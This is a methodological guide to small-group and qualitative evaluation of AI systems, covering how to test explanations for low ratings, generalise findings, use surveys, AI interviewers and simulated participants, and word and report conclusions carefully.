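Suppose a team considers only two explanations for the low scores, Brazilian Portuguese and strict raters, and thinks them equally likely. It then hears a participant complain about the gerund. The team guesses that the probability of such a complaint was 0.8 if the language was the cause and 0.3 if the raters were just strict. The odds in favor of the language explanation rise from 1:1 to about 2.7:1 (0.8 ÷ 0.3), a probability of 73%. These numbers are illustrative, and the next table changes them one at a time.

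| Probability of the language explanation before | Probability of a complaint if language was the cause | Probability of a complaint if raters were strict | Probability of the language explanation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% |

The second row is probably closer to the truth. The grammar was Brazilian, a strict rater would notice that as readily as anyone, and the moderators asked participants which parts of the stories felt "off". A complaint about the gerund was therefore fairly likely whatever had caused the low scores. It would have been more informative if the participants had never mentioned the language in six hours of discussion. With the probabilities in the first row, the probability of the language explanation would then have fallen from 50% to 22%.

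The team can multiply the odds a second time to account for the 28% of marked text that did not fit, but it shouldn't treat this as entirely new evidence. The same four people marked the text and took part in the discussions, so somebody who disliked the grammar could have produced both results.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one of the two explanations is true. Adding a third, such as the models' lack of information about Xichangana life, would lower the 73%, and allowing for combinations would greatly complicate the calculation. The exercise is useful mainly because it makes the team write down how likely the evidence would be under the explanation it doesn't favour. People who skip that step tend to count every complaint about grammar as proof that grammar was the problem.

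### Do people know why they gave a score?

A participant in a discussion may say outright that the grammar ruined a story. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about causes from such a statement.

*Causal Explanation, Qualitative Research, and Scientific Inquiry in Education* (Maxwell, 2004) distinguishes whether a cause exists, which experiments can answer, from how it works, which qualitative studies can show. It treats a cause as a real process that researchers can follow in a single case, as well as a pattern across many cases. For example, a reader might explain that she believed in the narrator until the third sentence, heard a Brazilian voice, and from then on noticed everything that was wrong with the kitchen. Her explanation would describe a process, which a comparison of average scores could not do.

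In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their own judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when an interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

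Another of their experiments more closely resembles rating a story. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent irritating, while most who saw the warm version found it attractive. The accent was essentially the same in both, so his manner had changed their opinion of it. But the students who disliked him said his accent had made them like him less. Similarly, a participant who disliked a story because it was dull could sincerely blame the grammar.

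Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer these questions by considering what would plausibly cause such a reaction. People will therefore be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Brazilian grammar in a story set in Mozambique is both, which is encouraging. But people can name a plausible cause that had no effect. When students read a grim passage from a novel, 86% of those whose version described a baby's messy crib said the description had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version left it out reported the same impact.

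Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong about what influenced them, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' explanations.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that critics of introspection have drawn the wrong lesson from the stockings study. It argues that the shoppers did not know what had caused their decision, but that this doesn't show they were unaware of the process of deciding. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is less help to an evaluator, who wants to know what caused a score.

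Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, offer stronger evidence in favour of asking people. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine features, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot, then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had expected about 0.44 for homes.

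The participants did more than guess from their own behaviour. Other people who saw the same choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately, with correlations averaging about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Still, participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it. A moderator therefore has no easy way to tell which participants to believe.

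Morris and colleagues listed the nine features for participants and told them in advance to pay attention to how they chose, whereas Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied influences that nobody would think to mention, such as an item's position on a table. Both kinds of influence probably affect how people rate a story. The Xichangana participants may be fairly good judges of whether language mattered more to them than clothing, but they would find it hard to notice the effect of the order in which they read the stories, or of the practice discussion on their standards. Asking them whether they were strict would be nearly useless, because they had never seen how anyone from another community scored.

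Researchers can also rely on what participants say about the story without relying on what they say about themselves. If participants complain that a text is full of Brazilian gerunds, anyone who knows Portuguese can confirm it. The team can then change the gerunds and run an experiment to see whether scores rise.

### A test that could decide

The researchers could regenerate the stories in Mozambican Portuguese and have people rate them blind. But the regenerated stories would probably also contain different meals and events, so a higher score could have several causes. A Mozambican editor should therefore also correct the language of some original stories without changing the content or pictures. Adding a few stories by Mozambican authors would show whether the raters ever give high scores.

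New raters from the same community would each read a random mixture of original and changed stories, with only one version of any story. They should not know which stories had been changed or that the study was about language. They will recognise Brazilian grammar, so the test can't be blind in the way a drug trial is. It would also be best to leave out the group practice session, or at least to record some scores before it. The averages below are invented to show what the team would expect under each explanation.

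| Explanation | Original stories | Original stories with corrected language | Stories by Mozambican authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 25 | 60 | 75 |
| Little knowledge of Xichangana life | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| Strict standards throughout the community | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Four unusual raters | 60 | 65 | 75 |

If scores varied as little as before, 20 stories per version would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 points among a given set of raters. Finding enough new raters is harder, and four more people from the same networks would be a weak check on the first four.

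Before paying for an experiment, the researchers could check the data they have already published. If Brazilian forms lowered the scores, any models that used fewer of them should have scored slightly higher. The scores are so close together that finding no such pattern would mean little, but a clear one would be useful evidence.

The result may well fall between the rows of the table. If correcting the language raised the average only from 25 to 40, the team might keep its explanation and attribute the remaining gap to the pictures. TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, cautions against changing an explanation to fit the results in this way in its *Process tracing briefing*. The more a team does this, the more important it is to derive new predictions and test them. Here, the team could show some raters the corrected text without the pictures. If the pictures caused the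 remaining gap, their average should be well above 40.

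## Carrying findings from small groups to wider settings

Suppose the experiment finds that new Xichangana raters score the stories 35 points higher after a Mozambican editor removes the Brazilian grammar. The developer would then know why the stories had failed with those readers. It would still have to guess at the reactions of other Xichangana speakers, of Angolans, and of Austrians reading stories written in the German of Germany. Each guess would need a different kind of argument.

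### Three ways to generalise

Statistical inference applies a figure from a sample to a population. This requires knowing the chance that each person in the population had of being selected, or at least having a convincing account of who takes part and who doesn't. The Xichangana average of 24.5 cannot be used as an estimate for the whole community because it comes from four people in the researchers' networks.

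An evaluation samples outputs as well as people, and the sample of outputs is often much better. In the study that turned workshops into rubrics, 40% of 50 generated pictures of guide canes passed the rubric. The 95% interval for the pass rate among all pictures the same generators would make from the same prompts is about 26% to 55%. A developer can use that figure if it takes into account that one person applied the rubric and that nobody knows how many blind people would accept it.

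Transferability is a judgement that a finding from one setting will hold in another. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba set out the idea in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They ask the original researchers to describe their setting in detail, and leave whoever wants to use the finding elsewhere to compare that setting with their own. The finding should transfer if the two settings are alike in whatever produced it.

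Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) consulted five Indian health organisations for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. One had built a chatbot that health workers hardly used, preferring to ask a colleague or search the web. A clinic whose staff also have colleagues and a search engine available can expect the same problem. The finding doesn't transfer to a patient at home with an embarrassing question. Organisations in the study thought women in particular might find it easier to ask a chatbot about sensitive matters than to ask their families.

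In AI evaluation, the model is part of the setting. A complaint people made about GPT-4 in 2024 applies to a newer model only if that model still does what they complained about. Researchers can usually check this by trying a few prompts.

The third route is through a theory. Robert Yin, whose *Case Study Research* is a standard textbook, compares a case study to an experiment. Both can support or contradict an explanation that also applies elsewhere, even though neither is a sample of anything. Mario Small's 2009 article *How many cases do I need?* similarly advises people who do interviews to choose each new case to test what they learned from the last, rather than try to make a few dozen interviews look like a small survey.

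Researchers can use a mechanism to extend a finding to a new setting only if they have identified the mechanism correctly and it also operates there. Perhaps foreign grammar makes a narrator sound like an outsider, and readers then distrust everything else in the story. If so, Austrians should react badly to a Viennese narrator who writes like a Berliner, and a developer can test that. The 35-point figure cannot be extended this way, because the size of the effect depends on how much the two language varieties differ and on what else is wrong with the stories.

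### Do the participants have to be representative?

Qualitative researchers often answer complaints about sample size by saying that they did not set out to estimate anything about a population. This is a fair defence of a study that reports what people objected to and why. Critics reply that the same researchers then write "users want" in their conclusions, which readers will take as a claim about most users. Bergman and colleagues, for example, disclaimed "statistical replicability" and then compared communities by counting their rules.

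Larger studies have the same problem. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* cautions that its interviewees were active users of Claude, the company's chatbot, but states that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively". The critics are right about claims like this. A small study doesn't always need a random sample, though, because a researcher can delete the claim about "users" and keep the objections and the reasons.

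People also disagree about how the public should help decide what AI systems do. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design procedures for this, and its call for proposals required experiments with at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, read the teams' reports and spoke to several of the teams. They question the assumptions that participation must be scalable, reach consensus and involve a representative public.

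They reject the idea that an organisation must choose between attending closely to a few people and dealing with many. One team proposed letting separate local discussions, each run in its own way, feed into a central one. They also object to consensus because people agree most easily on statements too general to use. Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but it is unclear how a chatbot should act on that. They add that a representative sample of the public may give too little attention to those with the most at stake. Only one of the ten teams specifically sought out such groups, namely disabled people in the United States and people from the Global South.

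Moats and Ganguly tried an alternative with some teachers in Kolkata, found through personal networks. The teachers asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected objections to foreign examples, such as a sentence about a quick brown fox, but a teacher said these were no barrier. When ChatGPT replaced the fox with the festival of Durga Puja, the teachers laughed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they liked the new sentence or found it clumsy. One teacher worried instead that ChatGPT might produce similar quizzes across the country and students would learn to predict them.

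The worry about predictable quizzes can be extended beyond the group on theoretical grounds, because it depends only on many teachers giving similar prompts to the same model. Anyone can check how much the resulting quizzes overlap. The remark about the fox is much weaker evidence about Indian teachers in general, since it came from one person in a group of the researchers' contacts.

There is also a good case for representative deliberation. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish between giving people access to AI and giving them a say in how it is governed. The two can conflict, because the public might prefer to restrict access to some systems. A group of interested acquaintances can't show whether the wider population has that preference. Random selection also prevents organisers from choosing people who agree with them, which matters when the resulting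 rule will bind everyone.

A random assembly can be a poor place to hear from a small minority. If a group makes up 2% of the population, an assembly of 50 people will include one of its members on average, and has a 36% chance of including none. A lone member may also hesitate to contradict the other 49. An organisation could use a random assembly to choose between policies and hold separate discussions with the minorities those policies would affect.

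Even a carefully balanced sample can over-represent AI enthusiasts. After the workshops, OpenAI noted that people anxious about AI may have been less willing to take part.

### Surveys built from what groups said

The simplest way to add breadth is to turn the discussion themes into a questionnaire, as the heart-treatment researchers did with their first interviews. If 400 randomly chosen members of the religious minority answered a survey about complaints such as the chatbot's use of the word "strict", the team could estimate how common each complaint is to within about 5 percentage points. Refusals may cause far larger errors than random sampling. If only 30% of the people invited reply, and 60% of them dislike the word "strict", the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

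The survey also lacks follow-up questions, and more people agree with a complaint when they see it on a list. Two Anthropic studies from late 2025 suggest how large this effect can be. In interviews, Anthropic asked Claude users an open question about how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they valued, and 25% of those in North America brought up jobs or the economy. In a separate survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic (2026) listed 20 possible harms, and 64% of respondents were at least somewhat worried about job loss.

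The differences between Claude users and typical Americans explain only part of the gap. Among survey respondents who used AI at work every day, the figure was still 54%. Much of the rest probably reflects the difference between raising a concern and agreeing with one from a list. A team can measure both by asking an open question before showing the list.

### Large samples divided by age, ethnicity and politics

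HUMAINE, a project run by staff of the research platform Prolific, collects preferences from far more people than a discussion study could. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 language models. The participants came from 22 demographic groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics, and each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

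Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. The analysis estimates the probability of each result:

P(A wins) = e^η ÷ Z, P(tie) = ν ÷ Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) ÷ Z

Here η is model A's advantage with a particular rater. It is the difference in the models' general skill, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The tie parameter ν measures how readily people declare a tie on the quality being judged. Dividing by Z, the sum of the three numerators, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two evenly matched models, a ν of 0.22 gives 10% ties and a ν of 3.7 gives 65%. Petrova and colleagues then weight the adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

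Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, a 2025 model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same two age groups. Some of this variation is chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have shifted the ranks about as much for ethnicity and politics as for age.

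The study cannot show why older people disagreed with younger ones. Everybody chose their own topic, so the age groups may have judged the models on different tasks, for example if older people asked more about health and younger people more about technology. The same problem undermined the comparison of communities in STELA. Having both age groups hold some conversations on set topics would help.

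The comparisons don't show why people answered as they did, and this is clearest in the ratings of trust, ethics and safety, where 65% ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. People may have found both models equally trustworthy, or a chat about sport may have given them nothing to judge. A moderator could have found out which with one question. Petrova and colleagues recommend scenarios designed to bring out such qualities.

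HUMAINE adds together its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so its analysis would miss a preference peculiar to, say, older Black Republicans. The census weights can correct the balance of ages, but not the difference between people who do paid online tasks and people who don't. A 70-year-old on Prolific is probably more at ease with computers than most people of that age, so the true age gap may be wider than the one HUMAINE found.

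### A health benchmark written by chatbot users

Samiksha, the Indian health project, gained breadth through its questions rather than its participants. Between June and August 2025, Hamna and colleagues interviewed representatives of the five organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen paid data workers then drew on their own lives to write 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

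One writer had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children, and asked whether it was true. Another asked what to do when older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Questions like these keep some of the depth of a discussion because they include the family and its beliefs. A developer can put all 810 questions to any new model, so a few hours of consultation can shape many later tests.

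A group of 23 data workers rated answers from three models and recorded spoken explanations of their ratings. They preferred Alibaba's Qwen3, but GPT-4o, acting as an automated judge, preferred the Indian model Sarvam-M.

The benchmark left out some of what the organisations said. They had stressed that a good answer should begin by asking for missing details, since people often leave out important facts. But the benchmark allows only one question and one answer, so a model that did this could lose marks for completeness. The organisations had also disagreed. One liked a reassuring answer that might be slightly too optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The rating form reduced all this to four criteria, such as clarity and accuracy, each rated "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

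The writers were aged 19 to 36, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The organisations work with poorer and rural people, but those people did not write any of the questions. No older people wrote the questions about senior care. The examples in the instructions influenced the writers, and one about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Because the project asked for equal numbers of questions on each topic, the benchmark cannot show which topics matter most to Indians.

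Hamna and colleagues call the differences between human and automated scores "population-level phenomena" and support this with extremely small p-values. Their tests treat each rating as a data point, which gives them thousands, but only 23 people supplied the human ratings. The result may well hold for other raters, but that needs to be tested.

### Interviews conducted by AI

A language model can interview thousands of people at once and ask each of them follow-up questions. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude prompted to act as an interviewer. It interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages, asking set questions and adapting its follow-ups. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

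The follow-up questions changed what people said they wanted. Many began with productivity, but when the interviewer asked what this would make possible, some described spending more time with their families. A questionnaire could have recorded only that they wanted faster e-mail. But asking people for the deeper reason they want something invites a more admirable answer than their first, so family may come up more often in such interviews than in people's actual reasons for using AI.

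With so many people, chance error is negligible, but selection bias remains. Anthropic points out that these people already found AI useful enough to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears. Leaving out non-users can substantially affect the results. In the survey of Americans, 70% of those who did not use AI worried about job loss, 16 points more than among people who used it daily at work.

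In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) show what such interviews can add to ratings. They had a language model interview people in Germany about migration for around ten minutes, then gave them a standard questionnaire. On an 11-point scale from easing immigration to restricting it, supporters of the Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal FDP about 6.5. Their reasoning differed more than these scores suggest. Social cohesion made up 19% of what Social Democrat supporters talked about, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues present these contrasts as exploratory.

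The researchers randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak, type or choose between the two, but could analyse only 571. About a quarter dropped out of the data because people had to type in an identification number by hand, a problem the researchers could easily fix. Others abandoned the interview, especially those told to speak. The people who finished rated the interview well, but anyone who hated talking to a machine was less likely to finish. Even among those who finished, many would have preferred an ordinary survey the next time.

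The best evidence on whether AI interviewers get good answers comes from a small experiment, *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 41 students to a text-chat interview about seeking help with their studies, conducted by either a small language model or a trained but inexpert human.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
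| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Average answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI interviewer collected more text mainly because it took 3 seconds to produce a question, while the humans took 39. The difference in specificity was not significant, but the data are still consistent with a human advantage of about 0.7 points, which is large on a five-point scale. Typing also held the humans back, because they could not use tone of voice or build much rapport. Guven and colleagues say their results don't show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

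In an earlier test with 399 people, *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (Cuevas and Scurrell, 2023) found that chatbots obtained relevant answers but seldom people's specific motives or personal examples. Those models are long out of date, and current ones can probably do better, but upgrading does not guarantee improvement. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with prompts they had written for GPT-4o, it asked too many questions and the interviews ran far too long.

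People interviewed alone never hear one another, so even a better interviewer would not replace a discussion group. Common Ground, one of the OpenAI-funded teams, came closer to a discussion by randomly assigning people from a representative sample to video calls of three or four, moderated by a chatbot. The chatbots were sometimes clumsy, but participants mostly seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them.

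### Simulated participants

A team that can't reach a group may instead have a language model answer as a member of that group. The most thorough test of such answers is *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, August 2026). This audit used a 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about organisational change, their engagement and their performance at work. It gave 37 language models profiles of these employees, with details such as job role and education, and had the models answer the same questions.

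Although the simulated answers had problems in the details, they usually got the direction of relationships right. Managers differed from other employees in the expected way, and better attitudes to change went with more engagement and better performance.

| | Real employees | Simulated employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of one person's answers (SD) | 1.19 points | 0.79 points |
| How well a formula fitted to the answers predicts other real employees' performance (R²) | 0.28 | −0.14 on average |
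| Indirect effects found among seven that were absent in the real data | 0 | 4 |

The models avoided the ends of the scale, which makes a divided group look more moderate than it is. A negative R² means the formula predicted worse than guessing the average. The "indirect effects" are chains in which one attitude seems to influence performance through another. A researcher who relied on the simulated answers would have reported four such explanations that the real data did not support.

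Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored overall similarity to the real sample. The best model scored 0.81, and a statistical formula that copied the patterns in other employees' answers, without a language model, scored 0.82. The real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89. Combining the models made the results worse because averaging removed the differences between people, and newer versions were not consistently better than older ones. The audit covers one questionnaire in one country, so the figures may differ for opinions about a chatbot.

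Other studies find similar faults in work closer to AI evaluation. According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models invented differences between age and gender groups and understated real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested simulated customers of AI agents in retail service and found them unreliable substitutes for real users, with signs of demographic bias.

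A better model might reduce these errors, but the team could not tell whether it had. Checking simulated members of a religious minority requires answers from real members, and a team that had those answers would not need the simulation. Accurate simulations of other groups are only weak evidence that this one is accurate, because a group that researchers seldom reach may also have written less of the text that models learn from. The audit's statistical formula has the same limitation, since it needs answers from other people in the group.

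Simulation is safer when real people will answer later. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to check whether demographic groups might read a question differently, so that researchers can improve the wording before the real study. The simulated answers are evidence about the questionnaire, whereas in a simulated interview they would be the findings.

Another objection would remain even if simulations were more accurate. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, warns that replacing real participants can take away marginalised communities' chance to shape decisions that affect them. A member of the religious minority in a discussion can complain that the team asked about recipes when the real worry was telling a company their religion. A simulated member might produce the same complaint, but the team could not know whether anyone in the community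 agreed with it.

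## Standards for reporting and for wording conclusions

Readers can't judge how widely a finding applies unless they know who took part, what those people saw, and how the researchers drew their conclusions from the discussion. Several standards list what to report. The best known come from health research, psychology and language technology, and none covers a small-group AI evaluation on its own.

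| Standard | Purpose | Most useful items for small groups |
|---|---|---|
| COREQ | Reporting interviews and focus groups | Refusals and dropouts, the moderator's relationship with participants, unusual cases |
| GRAMMS | Reporting studies that combine methods | Where and how the researchers combined the results, and what they learned by it |
| APA mixed-methods standards | The same, for psychology articles | Separate accounts of who gave ratings and who joined the discussion |
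| MMAT | Appraising finished studies | Whether the data can answer the research question |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Recording how people rated the output of language technology | How the researchers chose the outputs, what raters saw, statistical power |

*Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007) condensed 22 earlier checklists into 32 items. Some of these matter more when a study is small. The Montréal street project invited 28 people and 12 came, so the results could easily have been different if the other 16 had come. COREQ has an item for the number of participants but none for the number of groups, although two of the earlier checklists included the number of sessions. STELA's 44 participants could have sat in four groups or eight, and readers need to know which to work out how much independent evidence the ratings contain.

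The *Good Reporting of A Mixed Methods Study (GRAMMS) checklist* has six items, which O'Cathain and two colleagues published in 2008. The least obvious item covers any limitation that one method has because of the other. For example, raters in the study of African stories discussed 20 practice stories before scoring the rest, and the discussion may have changed their standards.

Under the American Psychological Association's *Mixed Methods Article Reporting Standards (MMARS)* (2020), researchers describe the sample for each method separately. Doing so in the role-play study would make it hard to miss that 38 people gave ratings but only two, both from the company behind the script, took part in the discussion.

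The *Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool (MMAT)* (2018) is for people who review studies. It starts with two screening questions, on whether the research questions are clear and whether the data can address them. STELA would pass the second if its research question was what each community objected to, but not if it was which community cared most about helpfulness, because the communities had read different dialogues.

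*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form for experiments in which people assess the outputs of comparable systems. It covers how the outputs are chosen, which COREQ leaves out, but it is designed for ratings. A team could sensibly use the datasheet for its ratings, COREQ for its discussions and GRAMMS for the combination.

### Do checklists improve studies?

Reporting in health research has improved since COREQ appeared, though perhaps not because of it. *A meta-review demonstrates improved reporting quality of qualitative reviews* (de Jong, van der Willik and colleagues, 2021) collected COREQ scores that reviewers had given to published studies. The average rose from 15.5 out of 32 for studies published before 2007 to 17.7 for those from 2009 to 2019. The table lists some of the items and the share of studies that reported each one.

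| Item | Before 2007 | 2009–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people who coded the data | 49% | 66% |
| Saturation | 20% | 35% |
| Refusals and dropouts | 39% | 45% |
| Unusual cases or minor themes | 62% | 66% |
| Participants' feedback on the findings | 19% | 19% |

After correction for multiple testing, reporting had improved on 13 of the 32 items, including the first two in the table. De Jong and colleagues don't claim that COREQ caused this. They had no comparison group, and reporting may have been improving anyway. Some reviewers may also have left out badly reported studies, which would raise the averages.

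Better reporting also doesn't always mean better research, since a team can fully describe a poor sample. *Critical Appraisal of Qualitative Studies of Muslim Females' Perceptions of Physical Activity* found that only 15% of 56 studies reported refusals or dropouts, but it adds that low scores don't necessarily mean the research was poor. Researchers can also satisfy some items with a mention of any quality. Any discussion of saturation counts, for example, so part of the rise from 20% to 35% on that item may consist of the unsupported claims that Braun and Clarke complain about.

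Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Reporting guidelines for qualitative research*, object to universal checklists because qualitative researchers disagree about what good research is. A checklist item that treats personal interpretation as bias makes no sense for an analyst who treats it as a resource. In a separate article, they argue that the COREQ checklist presents saturation and participant checking as universal requirements, though these suit only some methods. Cena (2024), in *Quality criteria*, warns against criteria that make qualitative studies imitate quantitative ones, for instance by relying on large, representative samples.

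Braun and Clarke still think guidelines are useful, and have written their own for the kind of research they do. Other researchers adapt COREQ. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes*, a review of research with transplant recipients, dropped 19 COREQ items, added four, and used the adapted checklist to find gaps in reporting without grading the studies.

The critics are right about saturation and participant checking, and a team should be free to mark such items "not applicable" and give a reason. The critics' objections are much weaker for factual items, such as who moderated and how many people refused to take part, which any team can report whatever its philosophy.

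### A power figure, a placeholder and a better habit

The Human Evaluation Datasheet has a question on statistical power, but two datasheets from 2025 with the same lead author show that the answer can mean very little.

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) reports a statistical power of 0.33. Five law students had judged whether GPT-4 Turbo preserved the legal meaning of 297 passages from insurance forms when it simplified them. A study with that power misses a true difference of the assumed size about two times in three. The researchers were right to publish such a low figure.

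But the power figure applies to a comparison of two automatic metrics on the sample of texts, not to the five raters. The answer also omits the size of the difference, which readers need to interpret the figure. By the usual large-sample approximation, the difference must have been about 1.5 standard errors, and reaching 80% power would take about 3.4 times as many texts.

The bigger problem was the raters, and more texts would not have solved it. Two of the five student raters were stricter than the other three, and agreement on legal meaning was only 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers reasonably see the disagreement as a natural result of legal interpretation, but they averaged all five scores, and five other students could have produced quite different averages.

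The second datasheet is from *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), in which twelve speakers of Quebec French picked the grammatical sentence in each of 1,761 pairs. In an anonymised version of the paper, the answer on statistical power repeats the wording of the other datasheet, but gives the power as "X" and the two models as "X and Y". Somebody probably copied the sentence and meant to fill it in later. The benchmark may be good, but a completed form doesn't guarantee that anyone did the power calculation.

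In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, a preregistered study from September 2026, Rahman, Sadek and Desai commit to reporting a minimum detectable effect beside every null result. They randomly assigned 200 Americans to discuss a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed AI-written text about it. Immediately afterwards, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal interests than those who had read the text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale based on ratings from 1 to 6. The largest gap between chatbots was 0.145 points, and the minimum detectable effect beside it is 0.372, which lets readers see that the study could easily have missed a gap twice as large as the one observed.

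They mostly keep to this rule, but they give no minimum detectable effect for one important result. By the next task, the differences between the chatbot groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points and were no longer significant. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.13, so the minimum detectable effect would again be about 0.37, larger than Gemini's original effect of 0.31. Scores in the chatbot groups fell significantly between the two tasks, so the effect clearly weakened, but some of it may have remained.

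Rahman and colleagues write that they don't treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, but in their introduction they write that people's perceptions of the chatbots "did not differ across providers". They are more careful in the results section, where they report a largest gap of 0.70 points on a seven-point scale, just below the minimum detectable effect of 0.73. Qualifications in the results are often missing from the introduction or abstract, so a team should check those two sections against the results last.

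### What each kind of evidence allows a team to write

The table lists five kinds of claim, using the example of a chatbot that suggests forbidden meals to members of a religious minority. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Least evidence needed | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| This problem occurs | One output that somebody has checked | "The chatbot suggested a forbidden dish to a user who had stated their religion" |
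| This is how it arises | Evidence that fits this explanation better than its rivals and, for a causal claim, a test that changes only the suspected cause | Before the test: "Participants blamed the forbidden dishes for their low scores." After it: "Removing the dishes raised these participants' scores" |
| These participants differed | Private scores from everyone for the same outputs | "The five minority participants averaged 3 and the other fifteen averaged 5" |
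| These populations differ | Samples that can stand for both populations, the same outputs, comparable use of the scale, and an interval that excludes zero after allowing for clustering and multiple tests | "Members of the minority rate the chatbot 1 to 2 points lower on average than other residents do" |
| This share of people holds the view | A random sample of a defined population, few refusals, and the same question for everyone | "An estimated 40% of adult members object to the suggestions (95% interval 35% to 45%)" |

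These claims can be established independently of one another. A good survey can establish that 40% of people object without revealing how the problem arises, and one conversation log can be enough to establish that the problem occurs.

The first claim should include the model's name and the date. It doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but the developer can find out by repeating the prompt, and then report that the chatbot suggested a forbidden dish in, say, 14 of 50 attempts.

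The claim that these participants differed needs no significance test because it is only about them. If the groups saw different outputs, though, the team can say only that one group gave lower scores to what it saw. Many larger studies can support a broader claim, but not one about a whole population. The 637 people who judged AI-generated images all came from one recruitment platform, so "raters on this platform" is safer than "Americans" or "women".

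A claim that a finding transfers to other settings should state the condition it depends on, as in "Staff at other clinics may also ignore the chatbot if they can easily ask a colleague."

The next table corrects four overreaching sentences. Both the sentences and the studies behind them are invented.

| Overreaching sentence | What the researchers did | What they could write |
|---|---|---|
| "Nurses do not trust AI note-taking." | Held three discussions with 12 nurses from one hospital | "Nine of 12 nurses from one hospital said they would recheck every note." |
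| "Older and younger people find the assistant equally helpful." | Collected private ratings from 15 older and 15 younger people, whose averages differed by 0.4 points out of 7 (p = 0.47) | "We detected no difference between the age groups, but a gap of up to 1.5 points is compatible with the data." |
| "Women scored the tutor lower because it was condescending." | Compared ten women with ten men, then heard four of the women call the tutor condescending | "The women's average was lower, and four of the ten called the tutor condescending. We did not test whether its tone affected their scores." |
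| "60% of Deaf people find the signing avatar offensive." | Asked ten members of one Deaf club for a show of hands after a discussion | "After a discussion, six of ten members of one Deaf club said they found the avatar offensive." |

In the second example, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.5, and the true gap would have to be about 1.6 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the fourth example, even a random sample of ten people voting privately would give an interval from 26% to 88%.

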